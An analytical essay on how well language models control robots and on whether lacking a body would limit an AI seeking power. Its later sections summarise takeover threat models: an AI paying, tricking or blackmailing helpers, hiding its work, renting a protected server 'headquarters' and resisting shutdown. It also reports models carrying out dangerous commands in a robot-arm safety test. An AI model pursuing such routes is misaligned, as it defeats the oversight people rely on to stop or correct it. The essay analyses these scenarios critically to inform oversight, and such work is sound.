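In August 2025, Anthropic split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team finished its tasks in about half the time the other team took, and that only this team got close to making the dog fetch a ball by itself. Ilie, Freeman and Troy recall that Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the job alone because it got stuck working out how to connect to the robot.

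Anthropic later reran its robot experiment with Opus 4.7, which beat the human teams on planning tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams*. This is one of the few comparisons with people, but it somewhat overstates the model's advantage because the people were beginners and there were only three trials. A researcher also connected the laptop to the robot, typed the first prompt and approved commands.

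In 2025, Andon Labs, which had helped Anthropic run its office shop, tested language models on a more everyday task. Its Butter-Bench had them steer a robot vacuum cleaner through the steps of delivering butter in an office. The best model scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95 per cent. Andon Labs and Anthropic have since moved on to testing whether models can fly a drone, partly because fetching a beach ball had little practical use and raised little concern.

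*Claude plays robotics*, which Isola cites, appeared in July 2026 and tested twelve models. The results depended greatly on how the researchers connected each model to the robot. One set of tests used a simulated arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose each movement of the gripper themselves, the best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time, and several never succeeded. MolmoAct, a VLA, scores 86 per cent on these tasks, according to Understanding Robots.

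Berman and colleagues then let the language models supervise MolmoAct, accepting or changing each movement it proposed. All of them did much better than before, but worse than MolmoAct on its own. Mythos Preview in particular overrode MolmoAct too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete, Mythos Preview solved a fair share. Supervision seems to help with tasks the small model can't do alone, but to worsen its performance on others.

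The models often failed to locate objects precisely. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview a cursor that reported the object and distance at any point in the picture, its success rate on ten of the arm tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent.

The same problem occurred with a real robot dog. Opus 4.6 noticed a small bin and stated that it was safely off to the left, then walked the robot into it and dragged the bin along the floor with one leg. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot. No model completed a loop of the office corridors. Anthropic didn't test people on these tasks, but most could presumably steer a robot dog round an office.

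The models did worst with a simulated humanoid, which none of them ever got to stand up from the floor. Delay wasn't the reason, because the researchers paused the simulation while the model chose its next action.

### Astra and the block

Robocurve tested Astra two months later, in a trial that Isola also cites. Robocurve's co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that the success rate for putting a block into a bowl rose from 5 per cent with Claude Fable 5 to 95 per cent with Astra. 虎嗅网 gives the second figure as 19 successes in 20 attempts. With so few attempts, Astra's true rate could be as low as 75 per cent, but that would still be a large improvement.

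Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20 attempts, though for a person this is only a little harder than putting a block in a bowl. A block can land anywhere in the bowl, but the puzzle piece has to line up with the slot, and people do much of that by feel.

Results from RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, show a similar split. Astra briefly had the best average, ahead of models made for robots. But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did best on tasks that needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, and struggled to put tubes in a rack. The specialised models were better at precise movements. If the set had included a few more tasks like the tube one, another model could have come first.

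In Nvidia's simulated test, Astra succeeded up to 74.8 per cent of the time, at a cost of about $36 per success. A simpler set-up cost about $2 and reached 66.3 per cent. The best specialised model on the leaderboard had a listed score of 51 per cent, but Nvidia didn't rerun it alongside Astra. The specialised models that Nvidia did run scored 36.8 and 28 per cent, but they needed only milliseconds for each decision.

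Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, tested Astra on a real two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded 90 per cent of the time on a test of choosing the right object, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software. When Astra had to choose from ready-made movements using only a text description of the scene, it succeeded 25 per cent of the time on an easier test. This is a vendor's own trial, but it agrees with Anthropic's finding that how a model is connected to a robot matters a great deal.

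Language models can also write a robot's control software in advance. One such system, CaP-Agent0, matched or beat human programmers' code on four of seven tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

### A humanoid that can't do the laundry

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* gave nine models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted ten new versions of each task, in different rooms. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the models didn't have to do this themselves, which they had failed to do in Anthropic's tests.

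GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including credit for unfinished work, and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. The original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 on the same test, so the comparison is better evidence of progress than one between different benchmarks.

All nine models could walk the robot to its goal without moving any packages on the way. GPT-6.2 Astra also played every melody correctly on a toy piano and got every sum right on an abacus. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of only five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

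The robot's hands caused much of the trouble. According to Laurente-Ticong, in every successful attempt to move a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. This method does not work for a sock. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, despite being told it was fragile.

Refusing harmful commands would also be a useful safeguard if it worked. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) describes a safety test in which leading models with a robot arm carried out dangerous physical tasks up to 97 per cent of the time. A model might treat a real person differently from a doll, which can't be hurt, but it isn't safe to assume so. The models were following people's instructions, so the test doesn't show that a model would choose such an act by itself.

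### An AI with 900 pins for a body

At the MIT Media Lab, Cyrus Clarke gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 a shape display as its body. The display is a 30-by-30 grid of pins that motors push up and down. Clarke writes in *I Gave an AI a Body* that he set the agent no tasks and gave it one instruction, to "discover who you are through this physical form, on your own terms".

The agent wrote a program that made all 900 pins rise and fall slowly, like breathing. When someone asked why, it described wanting to exist and be present in its body. It then raised the outer ring of pins and described having edges for the first time. New movements took 30 to 45 seconds, mostly because the model had to decide what to do, so the agent proposed a set of ready-made gestures. The first six were ripple, pulse, yes, no, think and fear. It now also chooses emotions to express, films several versions of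 each gesture and scores them for authenticity.

The project is good evidence that a language model can work out how to use an unfamiliar set of actuators, but poor evidence that the model wants a body. Clarke's instruction told the agent that it had something to discover about itself and that it should look for it in the display. Breathing is an obvious response from a model that has learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that come to life. The agent's scores for authenticity aren't independent evidence, because the same model produced them.

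Clarke could learn more by giving the same agent the same display and asking it only to check for faulty pins. If it kept abandoning the check to make the display breathe, that would need explaining. A stronger test would use jobs the agent could do with or without the display, make the display the slower choice, and leave bodies and self-discovery out of the instructions. If the agent still kept choosing the display, that would be some evidence of a goal, though not of any feeling behind it.

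Clarke plans a controlled study of how people interpret the gestures, and the project may be best suited to that question. He writes that intelligence with a body "stops feeling like software", a reaction film-makers have relied on for decades. His first three videos drew more than 12 million views.

### What humanoids do unaided

Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while its competitor IDC put the number at about 18,000. Both figures are far below the millions of industrial robots already in factories, and they count sales rather than robots at work. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a robotics conference in Austin in November 2026, found that the main customers of Chinese robot makers are researchers at universities and AI companies.

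Videos of humanoid robots are a poor guide to what the robots can do alone, because a person may be controlling them from another room, which is called teleoperation. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event in October 2024, while staff remotely controlled much of what they did. Such a demonstration shows that the motors and hands are good enough for the job, but gives little evidence about the software. Even a robot that moves by itself may have practised only that task in that room.

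Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts a robot as autonomous only if it can perceive its surroundings, make decisions and act without human control. Most industrial robots fail this test because they repeat a fixed script. The autonomous robots in commercial use pick goods in warehouses, make deliveries and navigate under water. Purpose-built machines already do these fairly simple jobs well, so there is little need for a humanoid.

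ChinaTalk's reporters saw real progress since the previous year's conference but concluded that general-purpose robots are still a long way off. A roboticist told them that even a perfect robot brain would get only about a fifth of the way to having an impact on the world. The rest includes hardware, and the best robot hands on show cost $50,000 each. Most of the equipment comes from China, and in July 2026 the US government restricted imports of new humanoid and four-legged robot models, although Unitree has licences for its current models.

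Robots still depend on people to show them how to do housework. Maniformer, a Chinese company, pays people about $12 an hour to do chores while holding a robot's gripper and record their movements. It pays only for usable recordings and rejects many submissions.

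## Would the lack of a body hold back a capable AI?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that very powerful AI systems would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. He calls their lack of bodies the best possible counterargument, but replies briefly that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research and build a fleet of robots. They might not need a physical presence at all, since people already often act on behalf of others they have never met. In a footnote, he adds that AI systems could manipulate large numbers of people or pay them.

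How much the lack of a body would hold back an AI depends on what the AI is trying to do. It would be a small obstacle to causing harm, which might require only one helper for an afternoon. To hold power over people who want to switch it off, the AI would need many helpers or machines, probably for years. The lack of a body is at present an enormous obstacle to surviving without people, because the AI would need machines that can do every physical job that keeps computers running. Takeover scenarios, which are worked-out accounts of how AI systems could gain control over humanity against its will, often involve all three goals, and people who disagree about whether an AI needs a body may have different goals in mind.

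### Paying, tricking and asking

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, argues in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". It adds that even if robots were impossible to build, a very clever and very rich AI could pay or manipulate many people to work for it without their knowing.

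Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, make the same case on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* lists ways an AI could get people to help it: paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking them. It also compares the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison slightly overstates the AI's position, because a crime boss has usually built the organisation before going to prison.

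The page's examples are weaker than its argument. It mentions language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people, and a model that caused hundreds to turn up for a nonexistent Halloween parade. The parade is a poor guide to whether a model could get a hundred strangers to build something, because people go to parades for enjoyment and nobody in the crowd had a job to do there. By the page's own account, the model also wasn't trying to gather anyone.

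A third example is more worrying. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. These users were acting without pay to keep a particular AI running, and it had done nothing to organise them. Complaining to a company takes little effort, and many of them might have refused to do anything harder. Still, an AI trying to avoid being switched off could use supporters like these.

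RentAHuman's record suggests that finding willing people is much easier than getting a particular job done and checking it.

An AI with money could also act through ordinary business, which doesn't look like recruitment. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, asked members of an online forum how an AI could go from being the "ethereal resident of a computer" to controlling a lot of physical resources. One reply to *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* suggested running a very successful company. Another contributor objected that a chief executive can negotiate a merger but can't hire scientists and tell them to start mass-producing nerve gas. Someone else answered that a company like Google could buy up robot manufacturers without explaining why, and outsiders would come up with their own explanation.

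Both objections seem right. Money buys a lot of cooperation when each request looks like something a company would normally ask for, and much less when it doesn't. A patient AI could do a lot with normal-looking requests, such as buying land, chips and robots from willing sellers.

### A few people in a laboratory

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, rather than a workforce or robots. The 2014 request quotes an older version of this idea from Yudkowsky. The AI designs something that can build at a very small scale, and a person who doesn't know its purpose makes a crude first version from instructions. Each version helps make a better one until the AI has its own manufacturing equipment.

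If this worked, it would avoid most of the physical-world bottleneck, since only a handful of people would be able to refuse. But the story leaves out nearly all the work required. One forum member complained in 2014 that without stated assumptions about technology, such scenarios are just scary stories. Another offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone so well that it ends up running the finances of every big company. Its point is that spreadsheets later made such arithmetic widely available, and nobody used them to take over the world.

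Experiments are a more serious difficulty, because they take time and often fail. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much of that time intelligence can save. In an easy version of the task, where almost anything an agent tries is useful, a superintelligent agent finishes in 12 steps, only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one. In a hard version, where 75 per cent of the options are noise, the superintelligent agent takes 13 steps. It is now 7.5 times as fast as the ordinary agent, but only because the ordinary agent wastes so much effort on hypotheses that lead nowhere.

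If each step is an experiment that takes two weeks, the superintelligent agent would need six months for the hard task, while the ordinary one would need about 98 steps, or nearly four years. The superintelligent agent would be far faster than any human rival, but for six months its assistants would still have to keep turning up, order supplies, deal with failures and not mention any of it to a colleague. Each failure would also give them a reason to ask what they are making.

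A simulation whose designers chose its rules can't show how long real laboratory work would take. An AI might run many experiments at once, or replace some of them with calculations. But parallel experiments take more laboratories and staff, so the AI would lose the main attraction of the approach, which is that it needs only a couple of assistants. The paper seems right that anyone who expects an AI to gain power very quickly through physical inventions should explain how it would get the tests done in time.

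### Damage is easier than control

Another of the 2014 contributors brought up Stuxnet, a computer worm that allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Whoever sent it could break the machines from a distance but couldn't have used the same access to run Iran's nuclear programme, because running equipment, unlike damaging it, takes operators, materials, maintenance and people to watch for faults.

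Amodei makes a similar distinction about people who misuse AI. Someone who wants to seize power must become strong enough to overcome everyone else, but someone with little power can cause great destruction where attack is much easier than defense. The same should apply to an AI acting for itself. An AI's lack of a body protects people least against sabotage, because a connected machine already has actuators and the AI needs to control them only briefly.

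Killing everyone is far harder than sabotage. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, led a team that tried to work out whether an AI could do it. Their report came out in May 2025. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that even launching all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Something that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team considered disease and climate change too, and couldn't rule out extinction altogether. They concluded that an AI would need all of the following:

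- an objective to cause extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- a way to carry on without people, because it would have to finish the job after society had begun to collapse.

An AI would depend on people at first. To carry on without them later, it would have to build their replacements while they were still cooperating. That would be difficult to hide, though perhaps not if people wanted the replacements anyway, and companies already hope to sell robots by the million.

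### A headquarters that people can't switch off

An AI that wants to rule people instead of killing them has to stop them from turning it off. Holden Karnofsky worked through this problem in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that the AI systems are only about as capable as people, have no bodies, and for some reason all want to overthrow humanity. He estimates that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is over a thousand times as many copies as Google has employees.

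People could still attack or unplug the servers, so the AI systems would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies could rent it in their own names, making it hard for the authorities to notice. The AI systems might recruit these allies with deception, threats, or a sincere promise to treat them better once AI is in charge. They could also stay on a company's servers and produce convincing evidence that they were working on its projects. From the headquarters they would make money, buy more property and build military robots, until attacking them became as risky as attacking a small country.

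Karnofsky answers the objection that AI has no body by arguing that we should worry about it just as we should worry if a huge number of skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. This is a good argument that an AI could do harm remotely, but it leaves out people's most useful advantage over an AI, which is that its servers are on Earth and run on electricity that people supply. The people on the other planet would have their own food and power.

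A rented building full of servers needs a large power connection, cooling and regular deliveries of parts. The electricity company would be helping the AI, knowingly or not, and could cut the supply. Karnofsky suggests splitting the AI systems between several sites, some possibly underground, which would make them harder to find but wouldn't reduce the electricity they use. However, ordinary data centres also use a lot of power, and an electricity company has no reason to suspect a customer who pays its bills. His scenario is most plausible if AI is already in use everywhere when the trouble starts, because people would then have to switch off much of their own economy to be sure of stopping it.

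### Who would run the power stations

Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests what AI systems can do, has proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI. An AI population would reach it once it could keep repairing itself, running power stations, mining materials, making chips and growing in number even if all humans died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagree about when this might happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

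Cotra and Lee agree that AI depends on human workers now. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population, and Lee doesn't dispute it. This dependence isn't unique to AI, and a clever discovery probably wouldn't end it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that a superintelligence would be bound by the same physics as everybody else and would need "an energy industry full of equipment". The forecast in the paper's title looks much bolder now than it did in 2023, but better models haven't reduced the need for the equipment.

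Lee's doubts come mostly from watching machines that nearly worked. Six years before the conversation, he had seen small robots delivering lunches on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company grew a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a combination of reliability, maintenance and thin profits. A human hand has fine touch and heals when cut, while a robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

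Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee agrees that software matters but thinks current robot hands aren't good enough. Recent tests of GPT-6 Astra support both views, since the model handled a block well with a robot arm but couldn't do the laundry with a humanoid's hands.

Much of what keeps a chip factory running isn't written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks, and guesses that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this unwritten knowledge by then, because automating chip production is so profitable, and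 that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

Cotra's first reply is convincing for the chip factories themselves but, as the interviewer, Clara Collier, points out, less so for the thousands of more ordinary businesses that supply them. Nobody has much reason to train an AI on every quirk of a quartz mine. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle such jobs, so her argument depends on whether those robots will be any good. Trial and error would also be slow and expensive, and an AI whose own chips were wearing out would have limited time for it.

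A weaker form of independence could come much earlier. Lee accepts that an AI might run a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what it tells them, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has described the same future as one of "human meat robots", according to Windows Central's *Anthropic researchers say next-generation AI models will reduce humans to "meat robots"*. The phrase is slightly misleading, because people with earpieces are recruited helpers, not hosts, and enough of them could stop obeying to end the arrangement.

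An AI that already ruled people might have no reason to replace them quickly. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team from the Existential Risk Observatory, one contributor argues that an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out any plan. This is a reasonable objection to treating slow robotics as a permanent safeguard, but it assumes that people have already lost control. Until then, the AI has to keep the cooperation of the people who could cut its power.

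### What fast thinking can't hurry

In Amodei's definition of powerful AI, millions of copies of a model each work at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed, but the response time of the physical world may hold them back. Suppose a project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for deliveries and tests. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would cut the thinking from six months to about two days, but the project would still take just over six months. Making the AI even faster would save at most two more days.

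In a 2025 guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, and that it therefore can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a better program can't grant itself planning permission. They add that the limits should lie outside the AI, so their argument is partly a recommendation. Some limits are physical and will hold regardless, but people have to enforce others, and they may stop if relaxing them is profitable enough.

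The limits can also affect the AI's own thinking. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a system that improves its own software, and distinguishes what the software could do from what the available equipment can run. A better design is of little use without enough power, cooling and data-centre space, all of which take time to build. In one illustration, computing capacity doubles in just under three years. That rate is an assumption chosen to show the effect, which would be weaker if construction were faster.

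Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, accepts that physical production takes time but thinks people greatly overestimate how much. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely could also operate machinery. Workers have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a machine under competent control can do skilled work. At present there is little point in doubling the number of factories, because nobody could staff the new ones. Once AI can control the machines, factories can make workers the way they make cars.

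Binder estimates the possible speed from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, an aluminium smelter buys electricity and ore, and an aircraft factory buys aluminium. The US government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and related tables list their buildings and equipment. From these, he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if robots did the work and nearly all the output went into making more machines. Using only 2017 production methods, he gets a doubling time of about a year. Allowing for construction delays makes it longer, but still well under two years.

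This is a good reply to the claim that physical growth must always be slow, but it is a much weaker prediction because it assumes an AI that can do everything, robots that can do nearly everything, and owners who reinvest almost all they produce. A note on the Effective Altruism Forum accompanying Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, also argues that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder says that current systems aren't close to the AI he has in mind.

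The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not. If they are right, an AI that could only think would change the economy much less than one that could also build.

### From 100,000 robots to a billion

Lee estimates that going from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. It is easy to see where a figure like that could come from. Growing from 100,000 robots to a billion means multiplying by 10,000. Thirteen doublings multiply the number by 8,192 and fourteen by 16,384, so it takes about 13.3. The time this takes depends on the doubling time:

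| Doubling time | Time from 100,000 to a billion |
|---|---|
| Two years | about 27 years |
| One year | 13.3 years |
| Eight months | about 9 years |
| Four months | about 4 and a half years |
| One month | just over a year |
| One week | about three months |

At one doubling a year, the answer falls in the middle of Lee's range. So Lee, who is a sceptic, and Binder, who believes in an explosion, disagree mainly about when good robots will exist, and much less about how fast they could multiply after that.

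The starting number of robots matters less than people might expect. Makers shipped perhaps 13,000 humanoids in 2025, and starting from there instead of 100,000 adds only about three doublings. But those robots can't yet do most of the work, and the process doesn't really start until robots can help build more robots.

Forecasts of the doubling time differ enormously. Binder's estimate of a year assumes existing American methods. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series behind his article, he estimates four to eight months with cheaper equipment and better choices among known methods. Without fossil fuels, he thinks it would take closer to two years. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for doubling every week. They expect AI to start by directing human workers, then use machines that can reproduce themselves, and eventually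 build things with atomic precision. A week is far shorter than any doubling time in Binder's tables, and would almost certainly require technology that doesn't exist yet.

Robot production can grow only as fast as the supply of its slowest essential part. An economy could double its output of steel arms every six months and still run out of chips to control them. For this reason, one reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck, but on balance thinks it probably wouldn't prevent fairly rapid growth. Electricity could also be a bottleneck. Binder expects the first doubling of generation to take about four years, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand, and the next to take about two.

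Today's economy also produces plenty of consumer goods but few robots and not many of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder therefore expects the economy's overall output to take several years to double for the first time after a suitable AI arrives, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gave a shorter timeline in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that superintelligent systems could create a robot economy in months by converting car factories, as governments converted factories in wartime. Robots do use many of the same parts as cars, but a converted factory would still need chips and working robotic hands.

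People can slow the growth of an automated economy by consuming more of its output. They now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. At that rate, going from 100,000 robots to a billion would take about 22 years. He thinks competition between countries and companies would push them to reinvest more.

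Lee's worry about repairs can be put into numbers too. Suppose a billion robots each need an hour's repair every week. That would take 25 million human mechanics working 40 hours a week, or about six million robots working around the clock, which is less than one per cent of the robots. Frequent breakdowns are a severe limit while people do the repairs, but the limit becomes tolerable once robots can repair each other and there are enough spare parts.

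Binder's figures for the cost of labour show why someone might want to pay for all this. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of a person earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That assumes the robot works as fast as the person and doesn't break down, which isn't true of the robots that recently took minutes to stand up three bottles. At a tenth of the person's speed, it would take more than a year to pay for itself, and repair bills would matter a good deal.

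### The last few per cent of the work

Even very capable robots would probably leave some work to people. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with specialised machines and hire somebody to carry the parts over or fix the machine. Binder thinks this would hardly slow growth at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before workers ran short. If people had to do only one task in 100, it could grow 100-fold, or between six and seven doublings.

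Binder's calculation assumes that people can move to wherever the work is. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, which needs somebody on site who is ready to do the job. The remaining tasks would also include crawling under floors to connect cables and climbing telephone poles, in many places. Workers could retrain, and some would relocate, but fewer would be available for each job than Binder's average suggests.

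Those remaining workers also matter for keeping control of an AI. A mine where robots do 99 per cent of the work may produce nearly as much as a fully automatic one, but it still stops if the person who does the other one per cent quits. Output could multiply many times while an AI still depended on people who were free to refuse, so economic growth would be a bad measure of that dependence.

The number of such people would matter a great deal. An AI that needed ten million workers would have to keep a large part of society on its side, or at least unaware of what it was doing. If it needed a thousand, it could offer each a million dollars a year, a total of a billion dollars, which a large company could easily afford. Cotra thinks the danger changes once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because a few people whom the AI had threatened, or who wanted it to win, could then be enough.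 Regulators could watch for that drop long before any robot army appeared, but they would need to know the number. Cotra's figure of tens of millions is a guess, and she wants someone to map the whole process, from mines and power stations to chip factories, and track how many people it still needs.
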